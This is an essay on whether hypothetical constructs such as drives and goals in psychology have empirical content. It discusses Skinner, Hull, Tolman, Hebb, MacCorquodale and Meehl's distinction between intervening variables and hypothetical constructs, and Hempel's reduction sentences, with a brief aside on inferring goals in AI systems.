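# Whether hypothetical constructs such as drives and goals can receive empirical content

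## How "drive" and "goal" became disputed terms in psychology

In psychology, a drive is an internal state that supposedly activates a class of behaviour, as hunger activates feeding. A goal is an outcome that a person or animal supposedly acts to bring about. Psychologists use both to explain behaviour, but nobody observes either one directly. They watch a rat run, eat or press a lever, and infer the drive or goal from what it does. This raises the questions of what would have to happen for a claim about a drive or goal to be false, and how much of the claim only reflects how people have agreed to use the word.

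The dispute grew out of circular explanations. A psychologist explains that a rat ate because it was hungry and then, to show that it was hungry, points out that it ate. The supposed cause and effect rest on a single fact, that the rat ate. B. F. Skinner, the American behaviourist, made this objection most forcefully. In *Why Organisms Behave* (1953), he argued that "He eats" and "He is hungry" describe a single set of facts, as do "He smokes a great deal" and "He has the smoking habit". Similarly, people say that a professor turns up in the wrong classroom because his mind is absent, or forgets to set the reading because it slipped his mind. The inner cause always has exactly the properties needed to explain the behaviour, which Skinner took as a sign that people were inventing it on the spot.

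### What breaks the circle

Skinner described a causal chain with three links: something that happens to the animal (a day without water), an inner condition (thirst), and behaviour (drinking). If the only ground for calling the animal thirsty is that it drank, the explanation is circular and therefore spurious. If the ground is that it has had no water for a day, the explanation is not circular, because anyone can check this before the animal does anything. Skinner still objected that thirst then adds nothing to an explanation that already includes the day without water. Measuring thirst directly would be better than inferring it in either way, because the measurement would predict drinking without any knowledge of the animal's past.

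To explain a rat's eating by its hunger, we need a test for hunger that could have given a different result even if the rat had eaten exactly as it did. Placing the cause in the nervous system does not by itself provide such a test. Skinner gives the example of a wartime disorder that people attributed to blast damage in the nervous system without direct evidence of the damage.

By the early 1950s laboratories had a routine for this. Verplanck and Hayes (1953), in *Eating and Drinking as a Function of Maintenance Schedule*, described the working definition of drive that most learning theorists then shared. The experimenter deprives the animal of food for a stated number of hours, and then measures behaviour that varies with the deprivation. A third step, which usually went unstated, is to let the animal eat until it stops. In their own experiment, twelve rats that had gone 21½ hours without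 food ate 8.68 grams on average in the next hour, with food and water both in front of them. The same rats ate 3.60 grams after only half an hour without food. The two figures could have come out equal. (Taking away water changed how much the rats ate as well, which complicates any simple reading of "hunger".)

Behaviour can also serve as the independent check, as long as it differs from the behaviour being explained; a feeding schedule isn't required. Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, worked this out for a related term, "reinforcer", meaning a consequence that strengthens the behaviour it follows. That definition seems to make "reinforcers strengthen behaviour" true whatever animals do. Leo Postman had complained that the law of effect, Edward Thorndike's principle that satisfying consequences strengthen the acts that produce them, was in danger of being reduced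 to the claim that an animal does what it does because it does it.

Meehl imagines a Martian who has never felt a need, watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. Over many runs the rat comes to turn right nearly every time. Turning right brings it nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. It also twists the rat's body to the right, lands it in a box with knots in the wood, and brings it to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter. This establishes a local law about seeds and right turns, and the Martian names the seeds a reinforcer. Calling them a reinforcer gains empirical content when the Martian tests whether they also strengthen lever-pressing, chain-pulling and marble-rolling, because they could fail every time. Meehl's Weak Law of Effect says that any reinforcer will strengthen any response the animal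 can learn.

A psychologist can likewise infer hunger from eating, provided that the next prediction is about something else, such as how hard the rat will now work at a lever. Meehl allows exceptions. For example, it would be next to impossible to teach a very hungry cat to carry fresh liver across a room and leave it in a box, because the cat's tendency to eat the liver gets in the way. If experimenters could blame interference whenever a prediction failed, the law would not rule out any result. Meehl answers that they can identify the interfering response and can know from separate study that the species is able to learn the act, but the law keeps its content only as long as experimenters actually make these checks.

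### Content, tests and dispositions

The empirical content of a claim is the set of possible observations it rules out. "The rat will eat or it will not" rules out nothing, so it has no empirical content. "Rats eat when they are hungry" has none either if "hungry" just means "eating". If "hungry" means "23 hours without food", the sentence rules out a rat that goes 23 hours without food and then does not eat when offered some.

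Observation terms, such as "eats", "grams of food" and "hours since the last meal", describe things people can see or measure. Theoretical terms refer to things people infer, such as electrons, or hunger when it means an inner state rather than the time since the last meal. The border between the two is not sharp, but the examples that matter here fall clearly on one side or the other.

An operational definition equates a term with the result of a specified test, as in "Let 'hungry' mean '23 hours without food'". Such a definition specifies when to use the word and cannot be false, so by itself it has no empirical content. Meehl gives the example of a definition of "unicorn", which settles what to call a unicorn but not whether any exist. A term gains empirical content from the laws in which it appears. Operational definitions also multiply concepts. Carl Warden, an early experimenter on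 drives, measured the strength of hunger by how often a rat would cross an electrified grille to reach food. Hours without food, grams eaten and grille crossings are, strictly, three concepts under one name, and only experiments can establish whether they rise and fall together.

Many words in psychology work like "soluble". Calling a dry sugar lump soluble means that it would dissolve if put in water. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables* (MacCorquodale and Meehl, 1948) gives the electrical resistance of a wire as an example, since stating the resistance means stating how much current a given voltage will produce. The paper puts "drive", as Skinner used the word, in the same class, and contrasts all such terms with "electron", which supposedly names an entity.

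Whether a term has testable consequences is a separate question from whether it names something real. "This sugar lump is soluble" implies that the lump will dissolve in a glass of water, and people could test that long before they knew what in the sugar was responsible. Similarly, a hunger drive could pass every behavioural test and still be only a name for the effects of fasting. Someone could also posit a real brain process before there was any way to detect it. Skinner kept the two questions apart when he said that inner states were irrelevant to the analysis of behaviour but did not deny that they existed.

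### From Woodworth to Skinner

Robert Woodworth introduced "drive" to American psychology in 1918. In *Drives*, Young and Brown (1968) point out that he took the word from mechanics, not biology. In a machine, the drive is the power that makes the mechanism go. In *Dynamic Psychology*, Woodworth (1918) wanted to make the same division for people. For a baseball pitcher, how he aims and judges the curve is a problem of mechanism, while why he pitches at all, or tries harder against one batter than another, is a problem of drive.

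For drives in animals, Woodworth had stronger evidence than an analogy. A hunting dog that loses the trail explores the area. If scents were carrying it from one reflex to the next, it would stop hunting when the scent stopped, or follow the trail back. Since no outside stimulus produces the search, Woodworth concluded that an inner drive must, and that this drive was aimed at capturing the prey. The dog's behaviour is evidence against a mere chain of reflexes, but it is much weaker evidence that the goal is capture, because a dog trying only to recover the scent would explore in the same way. Woodworth accepted that he was inferring the drive rather than observing it, and thought psychology was no worse off in this respect than other sciences.

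Other psychologists took up the word and began to study several drives, including hunger, thirst and sex. Hebb (1955), in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, remarked that a list of drives can hardly stop short of five: hunger, thirst, pain, maternal and sex. When animals turned out to be active, and to learn, with little sign of any of these, some theorists added drives for activity, exploration and manipulation. Multiplying drives brought back circular explanations, because a drive to explore that psychologists know only from exploring can't explain exploring, just as a hunger they know only from eating can't explain eating. William McDougall had a different complaint. In *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, he wrote that American colleagues were busy with "drives" while recognising goal-seeking only grudgingly. To him, a drive was an active striving toward a goal.

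Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964) credits Tolman with being the first to recognise that understanding animal behaviour requires concepts of purpose and knowledge that can be studied experimentally. In 1938 Tolman listed the observable conditions that determine whether a rat turns left or right at a fork in a maze, and paired each with an inner state. According to UTEP's teaching page *Edward Tolman*, he paired the feeding schedule with "demand", the kind of reward with "appetite", and earlier runs through the maze with "hypothesis". An experimenter can study each state by varying its condition and holding the others constant. Tolman called the states "intervening variables" and defended them as a useful way of breaking a complicated function into manageable parts. This modest claim leaves open whether anything inside the rat corresponds to "demand".

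Clark Hull wanted equations. About 1930, according to the autobiography that the National Academy of Sciences memoir of Hull quotes, he came to the conclusion that psychology is a natural science whose primary laws would fit into a moderate number of ordinary equations. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943) drive became a quantity, D. Hull gave each bodily need its own internal stimuli, which strengthen only the responses relevant to that need, but D itself was general and strengthened whatever responses happened to be under way. In the version of the formula that Dewey (2007) presents, drive multiplies habit strength. In its simplest form:

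tendency to respond = D × H

where H is the strength of the habit. The multiplication has consequences. Raising drive from D₁ to D₂ raises the tendency by (D₂ − D₁) × H, so extra hunger should make more difference to a well-practised habit than to a weak one. If drive merely added to habit, it would make the same difference to both. And since D is general, thirst should strengthen habits that the animal learned for food, which experimenters could check. Hull insisted that such terms have observable anchors on both sides, conditions going in and behaviour coming out. He also expected to be corrected. Hull's *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, a list dated November 1949, has D in its first postulate and comes with a warning that new facts were certain to force more revisions.

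Skinner distrusted drives and goals as explanations, though he continued to use the word "drive". He observed that people posit a state of hunger only because rats do not always eat the food in front of them. He attributed this variation to feeding and fasting, and treated "drive" as a label for their effects on a class of reflexes. He had called such conditions "third variables", whereas Tolman called them "intervening". In a remark reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 10*, he wondered whether this was where his approach diverged from what would become cognitive psychology. He also objected to explanations based on goals, arguing in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (Skinner, 1950) that explaining an act by the animal's expectation of food leaves the expectation unexplained.

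### A hypothesis or a choice of description

These disputes produced two answers. The first was that attributing a drive or a goal to an animal is a hypothesis, which may be wrong. Hebb, for example, defined drive as the hypothesis that the energy of behaviour comes from a special process, distinct from the processes that steer it. In the 1940s he thought the idea superfluous, because nerve cells had been found to fire without any outside stimulus and so needed nothing extra to set them going. By 1955 he had changed his mind, for two reasons. Physiologists had found a diffuse arousal system in the brain stem, without which sensory signals reach the cortex but go no farther. There was also an experiment that paid college students $20 a day to do nothing and to see and hear very little. After four or five hours they reported that they could not follow a connected train of thought, which was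 hard to reconcile with a brain that motivates itself. Hebb now identified general drive with activity in the arousal system.

Evidence had changed Hebb's mind in both directions, whether or not he was right about the brain stem, and evidence does not change a definition in that way. A hypothesis can also be discarded. In 1958 Robert Bolles suggested that psychologists talked of a general drive only because they knew too little about the stimuli that go with each need, and could drop the idea once they knew more.

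The other answer is that attributing a drive or a goal means choosing a description. In a 1938 passage reprinted in Verplanck's *Burrhus F. Skinner* (1954), Skinner called his own terms "convenient representations of things already known" and denied that they were hypotheses to prove or disprove. Two psychologists might agree about every feeding schedule and every lever press, past and future, and still disagree about whether the rat has a hunger drive. Skinner would say they are arguing about vocabulary, while Hebb would say one of them may be mistaken.

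A description can still have empirical content. Skinner's "drive" summarises laws about fasting and eating that could have been false. A term loses its empirical content when the describer can fit it to any behaviour. If we say that a rat running to food wants the food, and that a rat sitting still wants rest more, then nothing either rat does could count against the description.

The same choice comes up for machines. People explain an AI system's behaviour by its goals, but they often infer those goals from that behaviour, so the explanation can be as circular as it was with the rat. Researchers can record far more of what happens inside a program than Hull or Skinner could inside an animal, but they still have to say which recording would show that the goal was missing.

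## Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

Skinner and Hebb used the word "drive" in different senses, and in the 1940s psychologists had no agreed way to mark the difference. Hull treated symbolic constructs, intervening variables and hypothetical entities as much the same thing. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl, both at the University of Minnesota, thought this confusion did harm in two ways. Some psychologists used "hypothetical" as an insult and hardly dared go beyond their data. Others argued that if physicists could have neutrons, psychologists could have a libido that gets dammed up and flows back into its old channels. MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed reserving "intervening variable" for a quantity that only summarises relations among observed variables, and using "hypothetical construct" for a concept that posits an unobserved entity or process.

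People disagree about whether habit strength, drive and the super-ego are entities, so asking whether a term names an entity does not settle whether it is an intervening variable or a hypothetical construct. MacCorquodale and Meehl instead looked at how each kind of concept relates to the observed laws that support it, and found three differences.

### How each kind relates to the observed laws

Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs differ partly in vocabulary. People can trace every word in the definition of an intervening variable back to observations. For example, a wire's resistance is voltage divided by current, and meters measure both. Statements about electrons, which are hypothetical constructs, also rest on meter readings, but they mention particles that no meter shows. By 1948, even the positivist philosophers, who had tried hardest to tie meaning to observation, no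 longer held that the readings were all such a statement meant.

Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs also differ in what must be true for a statement about them to hold. Resistance is an intervening variable. If 10 volts produces 2 amperes in a wire, 20 volts produces 4, and so on in proportion, then the wire has a resistance of 5 ohms. If the proportion fails, the wire has no single resistance. The observed law is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the statement about resistance.

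Compare the behaviour of a gas. At a steady temperature, its pressure times its volume stays constant, PV = K, which anyone with a piston and a gauge can check. Kinetic theory explains this by supposing that the gas consists of tiny particles that obey the laws of mechanics, bounce without losing energy and do not attract one another. Working out how hard they strike the walls gives

PV = (number of particles × mass of each × average squared speed) ÷ 3

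At a steady temperature the particles' average energy of motion does not change, so the right side of the equation is constant and PV = K follows. The gas law must therefore hold if kinetic theory is true, but it could also hold if the theory were false. Suppose PV is 24 in some units, so that the product in the brackets is 72. Six particles of mass 3 with a squared speed of 4 would give 72, and so would two particles of mass 1 with a squared speed of 36. The value of PV does not favour either combination or show that particles exist.

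The third difference is in how we calculate quantities. We find a wire's resistance just by rearranging the terms of the observed law. To get the speed of molecules from P and V, we first have to posit that molecules exist and that one of the symbols stands for their speed, because neither P nor V refers to molecules. MacCorquodale and Meehl were less sure of this difference than of the other two, although they could think of no exceptions.

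Whether a term is an intervening variable or a hypothetical construct does not depend on whether it is expressed in equations or words. In the gas example, the equations of kinetic theory make no sense until someone explains in words what the symbols refer to. Skinner gave no equation for emotion, which he called a "state of the organism" that alters how strongly an animal responds. But he specified this state only by the stimuli that produce it and its effects on responding, so it is an intervening variable despite the word "state".

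### Hull's equation and its fifteen groupings

Hull's habit strength is their main example from psychology. In *Principles of Behavior* it is a product:

habit strength = M × (1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN))

Here w is the amount of reward, t the delay before the reward, t′ the time between the signal and the response, and N the number of times the animal has had the reward. M is an upper limit, e is the constant 2.718..., and k, j, u and i are numbers the experimenter fits to the data. The factors for amount and number rise towards 1 as rewards get larger or more numerous, while the two factors for time shrink as the delays lengthen. Hull found each factor by varying one condition and holding the other three constant.

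Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ceiling is 100 and i is 0.0693, which means that every ten rewards move the last factor half of its remaining distance to 1. After 20 rewards that factor is 0.75. If the amount factor is 0.8, the delay factor 0.5 and the timing factor 0.9, habit strength is 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 27. Hull assumed that some measure of responding is proportional to habit strength when drive and everything else are constant. If, for simplicity, the two are equal, the rat should score 27 on that measure.

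Hull gave a name to the whole product and none to its parts. MacCorquodale and Meehl point out that he could have named the last factor alone, as "cumulative reinforcement", and they count 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables that the same equation would support. This is the number of ways of sorting four things into groups:

| How the four factors are grouped | Number of ways | Example | Predicted score |
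|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 1 | 0.27 | 27 |
| Three together, one apart | 4 | 0.36 and 0.75 | 27 |
| Two pairs | 3 | 0.40 and 0.675 | 27 |
| One pair, two apart | 6 | 0.40, 0.90 and 0.75 | 27 |
| All four apart | 1 | 0.80, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.75 | 27 |

No experiment can distinguish between these groupings. After 30 rewards the last factor rises to 0.875, and all 15 groupings predict a score of 31.5. If the rats score 40, all 15 are wrong. So asking whether cumulative reinforcement "really exists" can only mean asking whether responding depends on the four conditions as the equation specifies. It would be meaningless to accept all of the findings and still reject habit strength.

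A defender of Hull could object that some groupings are more natural than others, because habit strength seems to refer to a lasting condition that training produces in the rat, whereas the timing factor alone does not seem to refer to any condition. MacCorquodale and Meehl found this plausible, but the equation does not contain that difference. To establish that habit strength is a state, Hull would have to add a statement that something exists, besides the definition "let this product be called habit strength". He could add such a statement for the timing factor too, for example by supposing that the signal starts activity in loops of nerve cells and that this activity dies away.

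Hull drew on experiments by Perin and Williams that varied both the number of rewards and the hours without food. A psychologist could write responding as a single function of those two observed quantities without mentioning habit strength or drive. Hull's claim that habit strength and drive multiply has empirical content, but that content belongs to the law relating responding to rewards and hours without food. "Habit strength" and "drive" are names for the two parts of that law.

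The names are still useful. "Drive" is much shorter than "the part of the equation that contains hours since the last full meal", and MacCorquodale and Meehl held that an intervening variable only has to be convenient. Tolman, however, thought that without intervening variables, experimenters would face a "humanly endless task" of testing every combination of conditions. MacCorquodale and Meehl disagreed because even a law with one variable has more values than anyone will test. Experimenters sample until they are satisfied, and they would have to sample combinations anyway to find out whether Tolman's separate pieces fit together.

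### Surplus meaning

Some of Hull's other concepts go beyond the laws that support them. A rat that has often eaten at the end of a maze can't eat on the way there, but it might make fragments of the eating response, such as small chewing movements. Hull called these fragments the fractional anticipatory goal response. They would produce sensations in the rat's muscles, and those sensations could act as stimuli for its next movements. This offered a way to explain why the rat behaves as if it expects food without assuming that it foresees anything.

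Even if Hull had derived every law of maze running from these small movements, and every law held, the rat might not make the movements, and some other process might be producing the same laws. MacCorquodale and Meehl use the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's term "surplus meaning" for what a concept asserts beyond the observed laws. Here the surplus meaning has empirical content of its own, because experimenters could look for the movements by recording from the rat's jaw, and might find none. MacCorquodale and Meehl note that the movements are observable in principle, and that Neal Miller's work had already produced some direct evidence of them without dissection.

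Hull's demand for observable anchors on both sides is too strict to apply to every concept. It would have excluded much of modern physics and his own anticipatory goal response, which MacCorquodale and Meehl considered extremely fruitful.

Hull's concept of inhibition is partly an intervening variable and partly a hypothetical construct. He measured the tendency to respond in units called wats, and inhibition, which works against responding, in units called pavs. One pav cancels one wat. Defined this way, inhibition is an intervening variable. But Hull then explained the rate at which inhibition fades by saying that the bloodstream carries an inhibitory substance out of the organs that make the response. Evidence that no such substance exists would refute that explanation but leave his equation unchanged.

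MacCorquodale and Meehl thought that a hypothetical construct ought to be true. Some theorists are content to treat such constructs as "useful fictions". *Deconstructing, Reconstructing, Preserving Paul E Meehl's Legacy of Construct Validity* (Maher and Gottesman, 2005) connects this tradition with the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and Hans Vaihinger. MacCorquodale and Meehl doubted that Hull took this view. They suspected that he wrote his papers on anticipatory responses because he thought these responses might really be occurring in the rat. They meant "really" in the ordinary sense in which Singapore really exists, not in a special metaphysical sense.

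### Libido and the next lower science

Libido was their example of a term that changes from an intervening variable to a hypothetical construct without notice. A psychoanalyst first introduces it as a general term for a person's sexual needs. Used this way, it only summarises facts about behaviour, so nobody can object that it does not exist. Later the same writer explains a puzzling symptom by saying that libido flows, has been dammed up, sticks to things, returns to earlier channels or has turned into anxiety. These explanations work only if something in the person has those properties. The writer did not state the properties at the start, and brings them in one at a time as cases require.

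MacCorquodale and Meehl objected that the libido explanation depends on properties nobody had committed to in advance. Many critics objected instead that libido is unobservable, which MacCorquodale and Meehl thought naive, since the same complaint would count equally against a large and useful part of science. The example also shows that a construct can have surplus meaning without empirical content. Describing libido as a fluid asserts much more than the observed facts, but the additional claims rule nothing out as long as the theorist can add a new property whenever a patient does something unexpected.

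They also required a hypothetical construct to be compatible with what people know at the next lower level of science, which for psychology is the study of the nervous system. Libido did not meet this requirement, because no known property of nerve tissue corresponded to its hydraulic behaviour. The requirement did not affect Skinner, because he made no claims about inner events that a physiologist could contradict. Verplanck describes Skinner's system as refraining from borrowing "mediating concepts" from unrelated fields. If a physiologist's account conflicted with Skinner's laws, Skinner could reply that the account must be incomplete.

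This requirement is sensible, but it is only as reliable as the neighbouring science, and MacCorquodale and Meehl admitted that it involved a best guess about the future. A Freudian could stop describing libido as a fluid in pipes and claim only that some quantity, when blocked at one outlet, increases at the others. A network of nerve cells might turn out to behave that way without containing anything like a pipe. Anyone who rejects libido is then predicting that no neural process follows this pattern. Such predictions can fail, as when new physiology led Hebb to reverse his position on general drive.

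### When one quantity has several measures

MacCorquodale and Meehl conceded a complication in the distinction between intervening variables, which have no content beyond the laws, and hypothetical constructs, which do. Physicists can measure an electric current by how much silver it deposits from a solution, how far it deflects a needle, or how much hydrogen it separates out of water. Each procedure could serve as a partial definition of "amount of current" (the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called such definitions reduction sentences). But all three can define the same quantity only if their results agree, and that agreement is an empirical fact that no definition can guarantee.

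Hull faced the same situation. His chain of intervening variables ends in "reaction potential", which is supposed to determine how quickly an animal responds, how likely it is to respond and how long it keeps responding after the rewards stop. If rat A sets off an average of one second after the signal and rat B after three, A has the higher reaction potential and should also persist longer when the food stops. But if A gives up after 10 unrewarded runs and B after 30, no values of reaction potential fit both rats. Hull's formulation leaves no unexplained variation inside the animals once the measures are averaged over many trials, so only measurement error could account for the mismatch. Apart from such error, the two measures must therefore put any group of rats in exactly the same order. This is a very strong claim, and in 1948 MacCorquodale and Meehl thought it remained to be seen whether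 the facts would support it.

An intervening variable can have empirical content. We can still keep the distinction between intervening variables and hypothetical constructs by adding the agreement between measures to the list of observed laws. "Reaction potential" then summarises a longer list, which includes the law that fast rats are also persistent, and the truth of the laws on that list is still necessary and sufficient for the truth of statements that use the term.

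This works for the measures that experimenters already have. Suppose someone invents another, such as how hard the rat pulls against a harness on its way to the food. If reaction potential only summarises known laws, it implies nothing about pulling, and an experimenter who gets a new result decides whether to extend the term to cover it. But most psychologists would expect the fast, persistent rats to pull harder. This expectation gives the term surplus meaning, even if they have said nothing about nerves, because it treats reaction potential as something in the rat that the known measures reflect and that new measures might reflect too.

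The two uses of "hunger" also lead to different conclusions when measures disagree. Someone who uses the word strictly as a summary has to conclude that there are two quantities rather than one, because a test that defines hunger cannot be a poor measure of it. Someone who takes hunger to be a condition of the animal can instead say that one of the tests measures it poorly. A rat may eat little, for example, because its mouth is sore. Researchers commonly talk this way in the laboratory, and after later experiments on thirst, agreement among several measures became the main argument for positing a drive at all. But a psychologist who can always dismiss an awkward measure as a poor one is no better off than the analyst who keeps adding properties to libido.

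### Where the argument went

Psychologists drew opposite conclusions from the distinction. David Krech argued in 1950 that psychology needs hypothetical constructs and should conceive of them as processes in the nervous system. Melvin Marx argued in 1951 that only intervening variables belong in a finished science, and that hypothetical constructs are acceptable in its early stages if researchers work towards defining them operationally. William Kessen and Gregory Kimble disputed Krech's view in 1952.

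Logic partly supports sceptics like Marx. The argument "If the rat makes small chewing movements, it will behave in such-and-such a way; it does behave in that way; so it makes the movements" is invalid, because many other processes could produce the same behaviour. MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted this, and remarked that all scientific hypothesising has the same invalid form. A sceptic can reply that scientists should therefore hypothesise less, because if the evidence supports only the laws, a picture of what lies behind them adds only something to dispute.

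But intervening variables are also risky. No finite number of experiments on rats can prove Hull's equation, so its supporters also go beyond what they have observed. More importantly, a hypothetical construct can lead to laws that nobody had thought to look for. James Clerk Maxwell deduced from kinetic theory that the viscosity of a gas should not depend on its density, which surprised him, and then confirmed it by experiment. He could not have deduced this by regrouping the terms of PV = K. His example doesn't show that Hull's anticipatory responses exist, but it does show that researchers who follow the sceptic's advice may miss such laws.

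Tolman came to a similar view. In a 1949 symposium discussion, he wrote that purely operational intervening variables gave no real help unless theorists embedded them in a model from which they could deduce new relationships. He said he would now give up intervening variables, in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense, in favor of hypothetical constructs.

How far Tolman had moved depends on what he originally meant. MacCorquodale and Meehl took his 1938 definition literally, as describing only a way of breaking up a complicated function. *E. C. Tolman and the Intervening Variable*, a study of his philosophical background and his writings on method, disputes this reading. It presents him as a realist about the inner states he described, misunderstood by both behaviourists and their opponents. Tolman's choice of example gives this some support. He illustrated intervening variables with one of Hull's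 diagrams, which included anticipatory goal responses. This puzzled MacCorquodale and Meehl, who treated it as a lapse from his own definition, but it was not a lapse if Tolman was a realist all along. Nor can we settle the matter by assuming that he took his method from the positivists. Smith (1983), in *Behaviorism and Logical Positivism*, concluded that Tolman, Hull and Skinner sympathised with positivism only on points they had already reached independently. Still, the 1938 wording does describe a summary, so readers had good reason to take it that way.

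Meehl's later work also gave hypothetical constructs a larger role. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how to show that a test measures a quality when no single criterion defines that quality.

The psychologist William Rozeboom raised a more radical challenge by questioning whether the textbook examples of intervening variables are really intervening variables. In *Dispositions Revisited* (1973), he denied that "soluble" simply means "would dissolve if put in water". In his view, words for dispositions are theoretical constructs from an early stage of science. On this reading, someone who calls sugar soluble is already referring to whatever in the sugar makes it dissolve, long before anyone can say what that is. The same would be true of resistance, which MacCorquodale and Meehl had contrasted with the electron. When physicists later explained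 resistance by the way electrons move through a metal, they took themselves to be learning about resistance, not replacing a summary with a new concept.

Rozeboom (1961), in *Ontological Induction and the Logical Typology of Scientific Variables*, argued that when observed regularities become complicated enough, people infer simpler states underneath them, following a standard pattern. He called this "ontological induction" and considered it one of the primary forms of inference. Hunger fits this pattern. Fasting affects how much a rat eats, how fast it runs and how much shock it will tolerate, and it is easier to think of one condition that fasting produces than to keep track of each relation separately. Rozeboom described the pattern as "primitively compelling". A follower of Skinner could agree and still distrust the result, because many compelling inferences have turned out to be wrong,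 and Skinner's complaint was that inner causes come to mind too easily.

If Rozeboom is right about how people use these words, the distinction between the two kinds of concept is between ways of using a word, rather than between words such as "drive" and words such as "electron". MacCorquodale and Meehl came close to this view when they noted that anyone can turn habit strength into a hypothetical construct by adding a claim about the nervous system. Suppose that every law about fasting and eating holds, but physiologists find a dozen unrelated processes behind these laws and no common one. Hebb would have to give up his concept of drive, while Skinner could keep his unchanged. We can find out which kind of concept a psychologist has by asking what he would say about such a case.

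Someone who uses "hunger" in Hebb's way has more difficulty explaining what the word means. If it means more than any list of feeding schedules and grams eaten, they have to explain where the rest of its meaning comes from. Positivists held that a theoretical term has meaning only if it is equivalent to some construction out of observations. In *The Crisis in Philosophical Semantics*, Rozeboom wrote that this thesis was "dead and past mourning", but that its defeat had left the meaning of theoretical terms as obscure as ever.

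## Whether unobserved states can be left out of a theory

The positivists' failure to translate theoretical terms into observations does not show that a science needs such terms. Skinner thought psychology could do without them. He argued that psychologists can ignore thirst even if it is real, so he did not have to prove that it is unreal.

### Skipping the middle link

In Skinner's chain, a day without water leads to thirst, and thirst leads to drinking. Suppose that the time without water determines how thirsty a rat is, and that its thirst determines how much it drinks. Then the time without water determines how much it drinks, and an experimenter can look for the law connecting the two without mentioning thirst. In a made-up example, each hour without water adds 2 units of thirst, and each unit makes the rat drink another half a millilitre, so each hour adds 1 millilitre to the amount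 it drinks.

The reasoning is valid as long as the chain has no "weak spot", as Skinner put it. If thirst also varied for reasons unconnected with the rat's history, hours without water would predict drinking only roughly, and measuring thirst directly would predict it better.

Skinner also argued that advice to "make a rat thirsty" has no practical use. Experimenters do this by withholding water or feeding the rat salt, so the advice is useless to someone who does not know these methods and adds nothing for someone who does. Hayes and Brownstein, who defend Skinner's approach, think a position should be judged by its own goals, which in his case were to predict and control an individual animal's behavior. By that standard he has a good case in the laboratory, where the experimenter controls the rat's history, but a weaker one for an animal trapped in a field, because nobody saw when it last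 drank.

Hull had also asked himself why he should use several equations where one would do. He answered that a cause must exist at the time it acts. Training that ended last week cannot act on a rat today, so it must have left something in the rat that can. Hull called this habit strength. A follower of Skinner could agree that training leaves something behind and still see no need to mention it when predicting what the rat will do.

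### The theoretician's dilemma

Nothing in Skinner's argument is special to psychology. The philosopher Carl Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, turned it into an argument against theoretical terms in any science:

1. If a theory's terms serve their purpose, they are unnecessary.
2. If they do not serve their purpose, they are unnecessary.
3. Either they serve their purpose or they do not.
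4. So they are unnecessary.

Terms for unobserved states are meant to connect observations, so that scientists can infer some of them from others. Nobody wants to keep terms that fail at this, so the case for leaving out unobserved states depends on the claim that successful terms are unnecessary too. Skinner supports this claim by arguing that if thirst reliably connects deprivation with drinking, then some law connects them directly.

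Some theoretical terms can plainly be left out of a theory. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" has exceptions, because some wood sinks and a hollow iron ball can float. We get a better law by introducing specific gravity, which is weight divided by volume. A solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. A block that weighs 600 grams and fills 1,000 cubic centimetres has a specific gravity of 0.6, so it floats on water, which has a specific gravity of 1. But we could replace "specific gravity" with "weight divided by volume" throughout the law, and its predictions would be the same. If every theoretical term had a definition like this, scientists could eliminate them all.

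### Rats that nobody tests

In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish proposed a definition of this kind for a state that Skinner particularly distrusted, a rat's expectation of food. Their definition concerns a hungry rat that has learned to run along path P to reach food at location L. The experimenter puts the rat back on path P, which is now blocked. Several other paths lead away, and one points straight at L. On this definition, "the rat expects food at L" means that if all these conditions hold, the rat will run down the path that points at L.

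Let C stand for the test conditions, E for running down the path that points at L, and Q for expecting food at L. The definition is then

Qx ↔ (Cx → Ex)

or "rat x expects food at L if and only if: if x is in the test, x takes the path towards L". In standard logic, an "if ... then" sentence is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. For a rat asleep in its cage, the "if" part is false, so the whole conditional is true, and by the definition the rat expects food at L. So does every other rat that nobody has tested, including rats that have never seen the maze.

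We could avoid this by saying that the rat *would* take the path if someone tested it, and that this is a matter of causal law rather than accident. Most people probably understand the definition this way. But in 1958 Hempel thought the idea of causal necessity was too unclear to rely on. He preferred a solution that Carnap had published in the 1930s, which moves the test condition to the front:

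Cx → (Qx ↔ Ex)

This is a reduction sentence. It means that if a rat is in the test, then it expects food at L just in case it takes the path towards L. The two formulas differ only for rats outside the test:

| Rat | Definition | Reduction sentence |
|---|---|---|
| In the test, takes the path towards L | Expects food at L | Expects food at L |
| In the test, does something else | Does not expect food at L | Does not expect food at L |
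| Not in the test | Expects food at L | Left open |

Tolman and his colleagues seem to have meant the reduction sentence from the start. They added that a rat does *not* expect food at L if, under the same conditions, it will not take that path. Hempel points out that their summary of the definition has exactly Carnap's form.

Carnap left open whether "expects food at L" applies to a rat that has not been tested, and so gave up the possibility of eliminating the term. We can always replace "specific gravity" with "weight divided by volume", but a reduction sentence gives us no replacement for "expects food at L" for an untested rat in its cage.

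### How two partial definitions make a law

Because a reduction sentence leaves cases open, psychologists can add another one for the same term. Suppose, as an invented example, that they also test expectation by putting the rat down at L beside an empty food cup and watching whether it searches the cup. Call the blocked-path test C₁ and taking the path towards L E₁. Call the empty-cup test C₂ and searching the cup E₂. We now have

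C₁x → (Qx ↔ E₁x)

C₂x → (Qx ↔ E₂x)

Neither sentence has any empirical content on its own. If the rat takes the path in the blocked-path test, we can say that it expected food, and if it does something else, we can say that it did not. This makes the sentence about that test true whatever the rat does.

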